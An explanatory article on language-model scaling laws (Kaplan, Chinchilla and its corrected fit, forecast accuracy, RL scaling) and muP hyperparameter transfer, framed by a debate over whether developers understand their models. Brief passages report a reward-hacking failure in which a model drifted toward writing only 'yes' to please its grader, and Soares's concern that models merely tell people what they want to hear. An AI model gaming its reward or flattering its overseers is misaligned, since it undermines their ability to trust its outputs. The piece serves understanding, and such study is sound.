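# Scaling Laws and Hyperparameter Transfer: Does Predicting Training Mean Understanding the Model?

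## Loss, compute and the dispute over whether developers understand their models

Large language models are computer programs that continue text, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their chatbots and coding assistants on them. Training a large model costs too much for developers to train many versions and keep the best, so they forecast part of the outcome from a series of small training runs. They fit a formula to these runs, called a scaling law, that estimates the average prediction error of a much larger model before anyone trains it. Scaling laws also help developers divide a computing budget between the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. In hyperparameter transfer, developers tune the settings of a training run on a small model and carry them over to a large one.

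People who work on AI disagree about whether accurately predicting a model's loss shows that developers understand the model. Some take it as evidence that they do. Others reply that loss is an average error, and that predicting it does not show what goals a trained model has or what it will do.

### How developers train a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. To run the model, a computer turns the text into numbers and passes them through one matrix after another, with simple non-linear steps in between. SE Gyges's blog essay *Do we understand how neural networks work?*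 describes every neural network as a big stack of matrices, which is accurate as a description of its structure.

Training starts from random parameters. The computer compares the model's prediction at each position in a passage of real text with the token that follows. The loss measures the error and equals −ln p, in units called nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is about 0.69 nats if p is 0.5, about 2.30 if p is 0.1, and zero if p is 1. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

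The loss uses logarithms because they turn products into sums, and the probability that a model gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens. For a passage of just the two tokens above, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and −ln 0.05 is 3.00 nats, the same as 0.69 plus 2.30 (up to rounding). Dividing by two gives an average loss of 1.50 nats per token. Since e raised to 1.50 is roughly 4.5, this is about the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over four and a half options for each token. Some writers use logarithms to base 2 and state the loss in bits, each equal to about 0.69 nats. In Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, explains bits as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to arrive at the answer. The token with probability 0.1 takes about 3.3 such questions.

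To lower the loss, developers use gradient descent. For every parameter the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little; the full list of these slopes is the gradient. It then moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all parameters before the step and θ′ the same set after it, L is the loss, ∇L is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter falls by 0.02. A training run repeats this step many times on fresh batches of text. Because a model might memorise its training text, researchers also measure the loss on held-back text. Scaling laws usually describe this test loss.

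Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Developers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of two numbers. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. Total compute is therefore close to six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on twenty billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The same compute could train a model twice as large on half the text, or half as large on twice the text. The compute-optimal recipe is the combination of model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

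Developers choose other settings themselves. These are called hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the parameters that gradient descent adjusts. One is the learning rate. If it is too small, the run wastes compute, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can rise sharply. Other hyperparameters include the number and width of the matrices, the scale of the random starting parameters, and the amount of text in each step.

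Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text of every sort. A pretrained model will continue any kind of text, whether a recipe, a court judgment or an insult, which makes it a poor assistant. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on examples of the conduct they want, such as polite and correct answers to questions. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. Gyges points out that the resulting model still predicts the next token, but now continues text as a chatbot would. However, the target has changed from giving high probability to text that people wrote, which lowers pretraining loss,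 to producing answers that score well.

### What each side claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity should not build superhuman AI with anything like present methods. The second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and the accompanying *Resources for Chapter 2* distinguish modern AI from handcrafted software. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, researchers first wanted to find the principles of intelligence and build a mind from them, much as an aeronautical engineer might study which shapes make the best wings. A more organic approach replaced that effort after it ran into dead ends.

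On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the question *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* with a flat no. They draw a contrast with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers, they write, could have said what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing it would alter the program's play. They do not dispute that AI developers know the matrices and the rule of gradient descent exactly, but they argue that this knowledge is at the wrong level, like a lecture on quantum fields given to someone who asked how a car's differential works.

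People who build these systems often say that they do not understand how the systems work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn this, and that they are right to be. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that a gardener can plant a tomato seed, water it and pull the weeds without any idea of how the plant works.

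Those who say developers do understand their models point to what developers can do. Developers know the training rule exactly because they wrote it, and they can record every parameter and gradient during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) concludes that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Developers can also predict the loss that a given amount of compute will produce. Lambert is certain that the leading laboratories ran scaling experiments on very large models before they committed money to the next generation of computing clusters. On this view, people who can forecast and steer a process on that scale must understand something real about it. The speech and language researcher Arlie Coles put the claim bluntly in 2023, saying "We do know what we're building and how it works" (quoted in Mind Matters, *Do AI Developers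 Really Not Know What They're Making?*, 2023).

A reader's comment on an earlier essay by Soares, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), makes a better case for this side than Coles's sentence does. The commenter says the Wright brothers began with the accepted aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong, and gathered their own by testing gliders and parts of gliders. A theorist of the day could have wrongly dismissed this as kite flying that had nothing to do with understanding aviation. Small training runs relate to large ones roughly as the gliders did to the powered aeroplane. Another commenter, who sides with Soares, rejects the parallel and says machine learning today resembles "ancient culinary arts and medicine", a stock of recent rules of thumb, because nobody can predict or explain how a particular system does what it does. The analogies do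 not settle much. The Wrights measured lift and control, which were what they needed to know about an aeroplane, and it is an open question whether loss is as relevant to what people need to know about a language model.

Hardly anyone now defends the much stronger claim that recent advances have "resolved" the problem of models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this claim to the US president in 2023, and later to the UK Parliament. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of models, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later conceded under questioning that it was untrue. Both sides of the serious disagreement therefore accept that the insides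 of large models are mostly uninterpreted, and they differ over how much follows from knowledge of training.

### Two questions in place of one

The question "Do developers understand their models?" combines a question about the training process with one about the model it produces. Gyges argues that developers must understand the process, including the matrices, gradient descent and the objective, since otherwise they could not write the code. But they learn about the trained model mostly by trial and error, and reading the training code will not reveal which poem it will write. Amodei makes a similar distinction in a footnote, where he lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as systems that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail.

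Knowing the update rule is not enough to understand the training process, because a person can know the rule exactly and still have no idea why repeating it billions of times leads to a smooth and predictable fall in loss. Simon and colleagues, who expect a full theory to come, call present understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, says that in many cases people in the field understand the details of training at a working level but not very well in theory. Neither judgement shows that the forecasts are lucky. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* draws a comparison with steam engines, which worked for a long time before anyone understood the mechanics behind them, and the builders of those engines surely knew something about them.

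The other question is whether developers can tell from their knowledge of training what the trained model wants or will do. Soares, in his 2023 essay, speaks of systems that do something akin to caring about outcomes, by which he means only how they behave, not what goes on inside them. In that sense, a want is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, including untested ones. Lambert trusts the loss curves but says it is not clear how the trends that developers extrapolate successfully translate into different behaviour. Amodei goes further and holds that developers cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful conduct as long as the models' internal mechanisms stay opaque. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models for alignment "is starting to get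 really hard" and that the field would need new techniques to keep up.

These are informed judgements rather than measurements, and some informed people disagree with them. The commenter who brought up the Wright brothers regards the success of constitutional AI, a form of post-training in which a model judges answers against written principles, as very strong evidence that models grasp the concepts in those principles. This would not persuade Soares, who thinks a convincing answer to a moral question mostly shows that a model can predict what people want to hear.

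The same commenter also describes a post-training run that went wrong. One model scored another's text by answering yes or no to a question about it. Text that contains the word "yes" makes "yes" a likelier next token, so agreeable text scored a little better than it should have. The model in training became slightly more agreeable, then began its sentences with "yes", and eventually wrote nothing else. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions. This should prevent such a collapse, but it failed here because after a few repetitions of a word, the original model also predicts more of them. The commenter could explain every step of the collapse afterward and ranked four remedies, but knowledge of the training procedure had not produced a forecast of the failure.

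## Scaling laws and compute-optimal training: what is forecast and how well

Developers predict the loss of a large pretraining run by measuring the loss of a series of small runs and extending the fitted curve to the size they plan. Nobody calculates it from the rule of gradient descent. Apart from scale, the small runs have to resemble the large one as closely as possible, with the same architecture (the arrangement of the matrices), the same mixture of text, and the same rules for choosing the learning rate and other hyperparameters.

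The curve is usually some form of power law, y = k/x^a, with constants k and a. Under a power law, multiplying x by ten divides y by the same factor, 10^a, whatever the starting point. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with steepness a. The line is easy to extend past the last measurement, but the small runs alone cannot show that it stays straight there.

### The power laws of 2020

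Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such lines to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained on as many as 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who guided the project. They found one power law for each of the three things that can hold a model back:

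L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where the model's size is the bottleneck

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where the amount of text is the bottleneck

L ∝ 1 / C^0.050, where compute is the bottleneck and developers spend it in the best way

Here L is the loss in nats, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute. The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly. With plenty of training text, the predicted loss is about 2.38 nats for a model with one billion parameters and about 2.25 for one with two billion, a drop of 5 percent. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The decline was strikingly regular, and the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues also found that, at a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent.

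Loss cannot fall to zero as models grow, because some of what people write is unpredictable to any reader, although the laws predict this because they contain no lower limit. The team noted that the curve would have to flatten at some point, but saw no sign of this in their own runs.

They also worked out how to divide the available compute C between model size N and training data D. Their formulas were N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers did put most of their new compute into larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

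### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different recipe. This team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the losses with a formula that has become the standard one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

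The compute-optimal recipe follows from the formula by school calculus. In these symbols total compute is C = 6ND, so a fixed budget fixes the product ND at C/6. Call that product K. Then D = K/N, and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(N/K)^β

A bigger model shrinks the middle term and, because it leaves less compute for text, enlarges the last one. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, that is, where the slope of L with respect to N is zero. Setting the slope to zero and multiplying through by N gives

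αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, the part of the loss due to model size, times its exponent, equals the part due to data, times its exponent. If the left side is larger the model is too small, and if the right side is larger it has seen too little text. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β were equal, both exponents would be one half, and a developer with four times the compute would double both the model size and the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for text from the formula. They also estimated the exponents in two ways without it. First, they trained each model size for several durations and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, trained various model sizes at each, and found the minimum of the curve of loss against model size. These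 methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for model size. They recommended scaling parameters and tokens equally.

To test it, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its compute budget was some 190 times the largest of the nine budgets used for the small runs. With N parameters, D tokens and a floor of 1.69, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 1.99. Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, though test scores are separate from loss.

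Nearly nine tenths of the 1.94 is the floor E, which scaling can't remove, so model size and text control only 0.25 nats. Chinchilla also fails the balance condition under its own designers' formula. The size side is 0.34 × 0.083, or 0.028, and the data side is 0.28 × 0.163, or 0.046, so the formula puts the best model for that budget well below 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that this method favoured smaller models than the other two and attributed the difference to how the fit weighted the small runs, but researchers found the real cause two years later.

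### Forecasts of single large runs

Developers use recipes to compare possible models, but they also forecast the loss of one particular run. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, a power law in compute with a floor c, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results from that run. The forecast was for the loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not part of the training data.

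OpenAI reports that the forecast was highly accurate, and on the published graph GPT-4 sits on the fitted line. But the company gives no figure for the error, and the graph's compute axis is in units of GPT-4's own compute, which OpenAI kept secret. Outsiders learned of the forecast along with the result. A forecast over a factor of 10,000 is impressive if it was as good as it looks on the graph, and it is hard to see what OpenAI would have gained from inventing it, but nobody outside can check it or find out whether the company made other forecasts that failed. The stated purpose was also narrower than understanding the model. OpenAI wanted to verify that its training infrastructure behaved the same way at every scale. (The same report contains a forecast of GPT-4's score on coding problems, a harder thing to predict.)

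Marin, a project that develops language models in public, has since published a loss forecast before training, which OpenAI did not do. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the team had forecast a loss of 2.252 for a run of 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute. The model was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, here 16 billion of 129 billion parameters. The run finished with a lower loss than forecast, so the model did better than expected but the forecast was off. Because the forecast was public in advance, anyone could check it against the result. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (Marin Community, 2026), the description of one model in a large suite of test runs called Delphi, cites a write-up by Will Held with a bolder claim in its title, "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate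 300× Past the Fit".

The cleanest published results come from models trained on particle-physics data rather than language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, none above 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and then tests it on five larger models trained afterwards, the largest with 113 times that compute. The worst forecast was off by 0.66 percent and the average one by 0.26 percent. These errors do not carry over to language models, but this is the right way to test a forecast.

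Percentage errors in total loss can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. One percent of Chinchilla's 1.94 nats is about 0.02 nats, which is some 8 percent of the 0.25 nats that further scaling could still remove. Predicting only the floor, the loss that scaling cannot remove, would already come within 13 percent of the total.

### Why the two recipes differed

The OpenAI and DeepMind teams found different scaling laws, which suggests that a scaling law does not measure a fixed property of language models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) set out to explain the difference in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They did over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, starting with Kaplan's choices and changing them one at a time. They tracked the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, which was 0.88 in Kaplan's raw results, 0.73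 after Kaplan's team corrected for batch size, and about 0.5 in Hoffmann's results.

| Change to the experiment, each added to the last | Exponent a | Growth in model size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices, reproduced | 0.835 | 6.8× |
| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.706 | 5.1× |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 4.0× |
| Decay the learning rate to suit each run | 0.571 | 3.7× |
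| Tune the optimizer for each model size, and drop the decay | 0.497 | 3.1× |

The last layer is a matrix that turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left it out of their count of compute. This hardly matters for a large model, where it omits around 10 percent of the compute, but for the smallest models it omits about 90 percent, so they appeared to need much less compute than they did.

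Warmup is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was longer than the entire most efficient run. These models had to train on far more text than was efficient just to finish warmup, which made it look as though small compute budgets needed a lot of text and larger ones comparatively little.

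The final change was to the batch size, the amount of text in each training step. With Kaplan's batch of about half a million tokens, a small model on a small budget takes only a few hundred steps, probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other setting separately for each model size, and got an exponent of 0.497. They also ruled out the explanation from Hoffmann's team that Kaplan had not matched the learning rate decay to the length of each run. Adding such a decay moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final result did not use it.

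Correcting these faults lowered the loss of small models considerably and that of large models very little, so the original fitted line had the wrong slope. I think how closely that line fit the data deserves more attention than it gets.

The exponents from the flawed setup fitted a power law almost perfectly (R² = 0.999), but the extrapolation from it was still wrong. A close fit shows a regularity, but that regularity may come from how the researchers set up their small runs.

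### The error in the Chinchilla fit

The odd result of Hoffmann's formula came from its fitted constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI fitted the same formula again. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published scatter plot by reading each point's position and converting its colour back into a loss. They got different constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

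Their fit matched the points better for two reasons. The paper had rounded its constants, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical data set. The fitting program had also stopped too early because DeepMind's researchers had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the values small enough to meet the program's stopping condition. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained the strangely narrow error bars. The paper put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

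With the corrected constants, the predicted loss for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens is 1.97 nats instead of 1.94. The size and data sides of the balance condition are both 0.028, so Chinchilla was close to the best split between parameters and tokens. The corrected fit implies around 20 tokens per parameter, compared with around 70 for the mistaken one. Chinchilla used around 20 because its designers had followed their other two methods.

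The correction barely changed the forecast loss but nearly doubled the recommended model size, from about 41 billion parameters (with the unrounded constants) to about 73 billion. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss changes very little with model size near the optimum. By the corrected formula, the 41-billion-parameter model, trained on more text, would have a loss only about 0.003 nats above the minimum. An error in the fitted constants can therefore matter little for forecasting the loss but a lot for choosing the model size, because runs near the optimum give very little information about where it is.

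The losses predicted by the two sets of constants diverge as compute grows, and their estimates of the irreducible loss differ by about 0.13 nats. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, split optimally between model size and training data, the original unrounded constants predict a loss of 1.80 nats and the corrected ones 1.89. The gap is then more than 0.08 nats, up from 0.05.

### How far a fit can reach

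Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ask how much of this trouble remains when nobody makes a mistake. The usual way to fit the five constants is to run an optimizer from a grid of initial guesses and keep the best result. They applied this procedure to four published sets of runs, including Epoch's reconstruction of the Chinchilla data, Meta's Llama 3 runs and a set from Marin. Then they searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set.

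For a given target loss, equally good fits gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. Part of the spread came from poor optimization, since the usual procedure missed the smallest possible fitting error by between 2 and 180 percent. Better optimization does not remove the problem, because two fits to synthetic data that were both within 1 percent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose a program that divides the possible constants into boxes, discards every box that cannot contain a good fit, and reports the whole range of forecasts that the remaining boxes allow.

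Scaling laws can still forecast loss well despite a factor of 146 in compute, because a large gap in compute corresponds to a much smaller gap in loss. Under Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, a 5 percent difference in loss amounts to a 2.7-fold difference in compute, and adding a floor to the formula flattens the curve further and increases that ratio. A developer may therefore forecast the loss of a planned run to within a percent or two and still have little idea how much compute it would take to reach a particular lower loss.

 

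In a simulation, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that standard confidence intervals are too narrow for compute beyond the range of the fitted runs, because they assume that the formula has the right shape. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows with synthetic runs that even when the shape is right, the forecast uncertainty due to the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs.

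Other researchers have tried changing the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links model size and data. On one public set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside it. The combined formula hardly improved on that, but with a different selection of the same runs it cut the error far outside the range to about a sixth. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, put model size, data, training steps and hyperparameters into one formula, which can also describe a loss that gets worse when the learning rate is too high or the model overfits. They report considerably better extrapolation than with the older forms. However, their formula has many more constants, and if data constrain five constants as loosely as Mlodozeniec and Frei found, fitting a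 longer formula reliably needs a good deal of data.

### What has to be fitted again

According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, a scaling law typically requires models that share the same architecture and distribution of text, and differ only in parameter count and amount of training. If the architecture or the distribution of text changes, some or all of the law's constants change too.

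The text is the most obvious influence on a fitted scaling law, because it determines the floor E. Computer code and forum posts, for example, are not equally predictable. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that the constants inside the brackets of their formula depended on the vocabulary and had no fundamental meaning. The exponents seem to vary less. When Kaplan's group tested its models on other kinds of text, the loss improved in much the same way, with a roughly constant offset. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* similarly finds that a simple shifted power law relates the loss on one data set to the loss on another, and its predictions held up at 20 times the largest budget in the fit. A developer with a new mixture of text can therefore reuse some earlier results, but the best split between parameters and tokens may still change. Besiroglu and colleagues note that one group found fewer tokens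 per parameter to be optimal with higher-quality text.

The formula also assumes that every token is new to the model. Hoffmann's team had more text than they could use. Once a developer runs out and repeats text, D no longer measures how much new text the model has seen, and the formula does not account for a model that memorises its data and gets worse on held-out text. "Optimal" also refers only to training compute. Marin Community warn users of the Delphi models that a smaller model with more training may be the better choice for answering a great many queries, because it costs less to run.

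The practical lesson of the Kaplan episode is that developers need new, properly tuned small runs when they change the architecture or optimizer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found laws from small models to be unreliable, but finds that with rigorous tuning the laws appear even at a few million parameters, though extrapolating them requires care.

A scaling law predicts the loss of a healthy training run, but not whether the run will stay healthy. OpenAI's report refers to the loss of "properly-trained" models, and a run can go wrong in ways that smaller ones did not. When Marin scaled its recipe up from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, most of it transferred, but the loss became unstable around step 70,000 to 80,000 and the team had to change the setup mid-run.

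### Reinforcement learning

Forecasting is newer for reinforcement learning and covers a shorter range. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) looking for a usable scaling law.

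The quantity they forecast is the pass rate, the average share of correct answers on mathematics problems that the model has not trained on. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, and a power law turned out to fit it less stably than an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 0.2, has a ceiling of 0.6, and B is 1, it reaches 0.4 at C_mid, about 0.56 at ten times that compute, and just under 0.6 at a hundred times.

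The forecasts also differ from those in pretraining, which extrapolate from small models to a large one. Here developers fit the curve to the early part of a run and extend it to the rest, with the model and data fixed. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve for an 8-billion-parameter model up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it up to 16,000 and extrapolated to 45,000. In both cases the later results lay close to the curve. They extrapolated by factors of two and nearly three, compared with the factor of 10,000 that OpenAI reports for GPT-4's loss.

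The ceiling depends on the recipe, sometimes on details that look trivial. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the default, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A method that leads at a small budget can fall behind at a large one, and some choices made training unstable beyond roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, leaving no smooth curve to extend. The study's own recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods and was chosen partly because it behaves predictably. Model size matters too. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the larger of the two models matched and then passed the smaller with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

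*MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning recipe that sustains long, log-linear improvement, meaning that each multiplication of compute by a fixed factor adds about the same amount to the score. This result is compatible with a ceiling, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. A developer whose run is still on that stretch can forecast the gain from the next doubling of compute quite well, but has little evidence for estimating where the curve will level off.

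## Hyperparameter transfer: tuning a small model to train a large one

Scaling laws describe training runs with well-chosen hyperparameters. Developers find these by trial on small models, because ten full-length trials of a large model would cost ten times as much as training it once.

Copying a small model's settings unchanged to a larger one does not work. In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) trained three language models that differed only in width, the number of values that represent each token as it passes through the network. With the usual setup, the best of five learning rates was 0.016 at width 128, 0.004 at width 512 and 0.001, the lowest rate tested, at width 2,048. The widest model reached a loss of 2.74 nats at its own best rate, but 7.25 at the narrowest model's best rate. A model that spread its probability evenly over about 15 tokens would have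 the first loss, and one that spread it over about 1,400 would have the second.

Developers used to guess how to adjust hyperparameters as models grew. OpenAI, for example, lowered the learning rate for its larger GPT-3 models. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) call such guesses hit-or-miss and propose a rule instead, the maximal update parametrization (muP). Greg Yang and Edward Hu had found it earlier while studying infinitely wide networks. The rule rescales the initial weights and learning rates with width so that the best settings stay nearly constant. Its main idea can be explained with the arithmetic of one training step.

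### One step in a two-layer network

Take a network with one number x as input, one number as output, and n units in between. The first layer has weights u₁ to uₙ, the second has weights v₁ to vₙ, and the output is

f = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) · x

In the standard setup, each u starts at a random value of size about 1, and each v at a random value of size about 1/√n. When x = 1, the n products of u and v have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output starts at a size of about 1 at any width.

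The slope of the output with respect to each u is the matching v, and the slope with respect to each v is the matching u. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 therefore adds s·u to each v and s·v to each u. Here s is a number that depends on the input, the target and the loss. Multiplying out gives the new output:

f′ = (1 + s²)(v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ) + s(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + s(v₁² + … + vₙ²)

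Squares are never negative, so the terms cannot cancel. The u² terms add up to about n and the v² terms to about 1, so the step changes the output by about s·n. If s is 0.01, the output moves by about 2.6 at width 256 and by about 41 at width 4,096. Gradient descent computes the right direction for each weight separately, but all n weights move at once and their effects on the output add up.

Dividing the learning rate by n stops the explosion, but the second layer then changes the output by about s and the first layer by only s/n. At width 4,096, the first layer has almost stopped learning. Yang and Hu's team found the same problem in real language models. In wider models, the output scores blew up after a single step, while the numbers that represent each word changed at the same pace as in narrower ones. A learning rate low enough to control the scores left the word representations almost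 untrained.

No single learning rate suits both layers, so muP gives each its own. In the two-layer network, the second layer's rate is 1/n, the first layer's is n, and each v starts at a size of 1/n instead of 1/√n. After one step, the u² terms contribute (s/n) × n = s and the v² terms contribute s × n × (1/n) = s, so the output moves by about 2s at both width 256 and width 4,096.

### The rule for the Adam optimizer

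Most developers of language models use the Adam optimizer, usually the AdamW variant, instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each slope by a running estimate of its usual size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whether its slope is steep or shallow.

Consider one unit in a hidden layer, a layer whose inputs and outputs both grow with the width of the network. The unit computes

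z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

from n inputs, each of size about 1. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight w is g·x, where g is the slope with respect to z and x is the input that the weight multiplies. If x is positive, Adam moves the weight one way, and if x is negative it moves it the other way. Multiplied by x, both moves push z in the same direction. The n pushes therefore add up, and one step changes z by about η·n. To keep that change the same at every width, η must fall as 1/n.

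The initial weights follow a different rule because they are independent of the inputs. Their products with the inputs have random signs, so a sum of n such terms grows only as √n. A starting size of 1/√n (a variance of 1/n) keeps z steady. At width n = 4,096, a hidden weight should start at a size of about 1/64, while the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

Suppose a developer tunes a model of width 256 and finds that a learning rate of 0.001 works best. A model of width 4,096 is 16 times as wide, so its hidden layers need a learning rate of 0.001/16 = 0.0000625. One step can then move z by about 256 × 0.001 = 0.256 in the narrow model and 4,096 × 0.0000625 = 0.256 in the wide one. If the developer had kept the rate of 0.001, one step could have moved z in the wide model by about 4.1.

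The same kind of counting applies to the other layers. The input layer turns a token into n numbers without summing over the width, so its learning rate stays constant. The output layer adds up n numbers to get each token's score, so its learning rate falls as 1/n and its weights start smaller than usual.

| Layer | Initial variance in muP | Adam learning rate in muP | Going from width 256 to 4,096 |
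|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant | no change |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n | divide both by 16 |
| Output | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n | divide the variance by 256 and the rate by 16 |

The standard setup uses one learning rate for every layer and gives the output layer's initial weights a variance of 1/n. muP also changes attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. Each comparison sums the products of d pairs of numbers, and muP divides this sum by d instead of the usual √d. Dividing by √d would be right if the two numbers in each pair were unrelated, but training makes them related.

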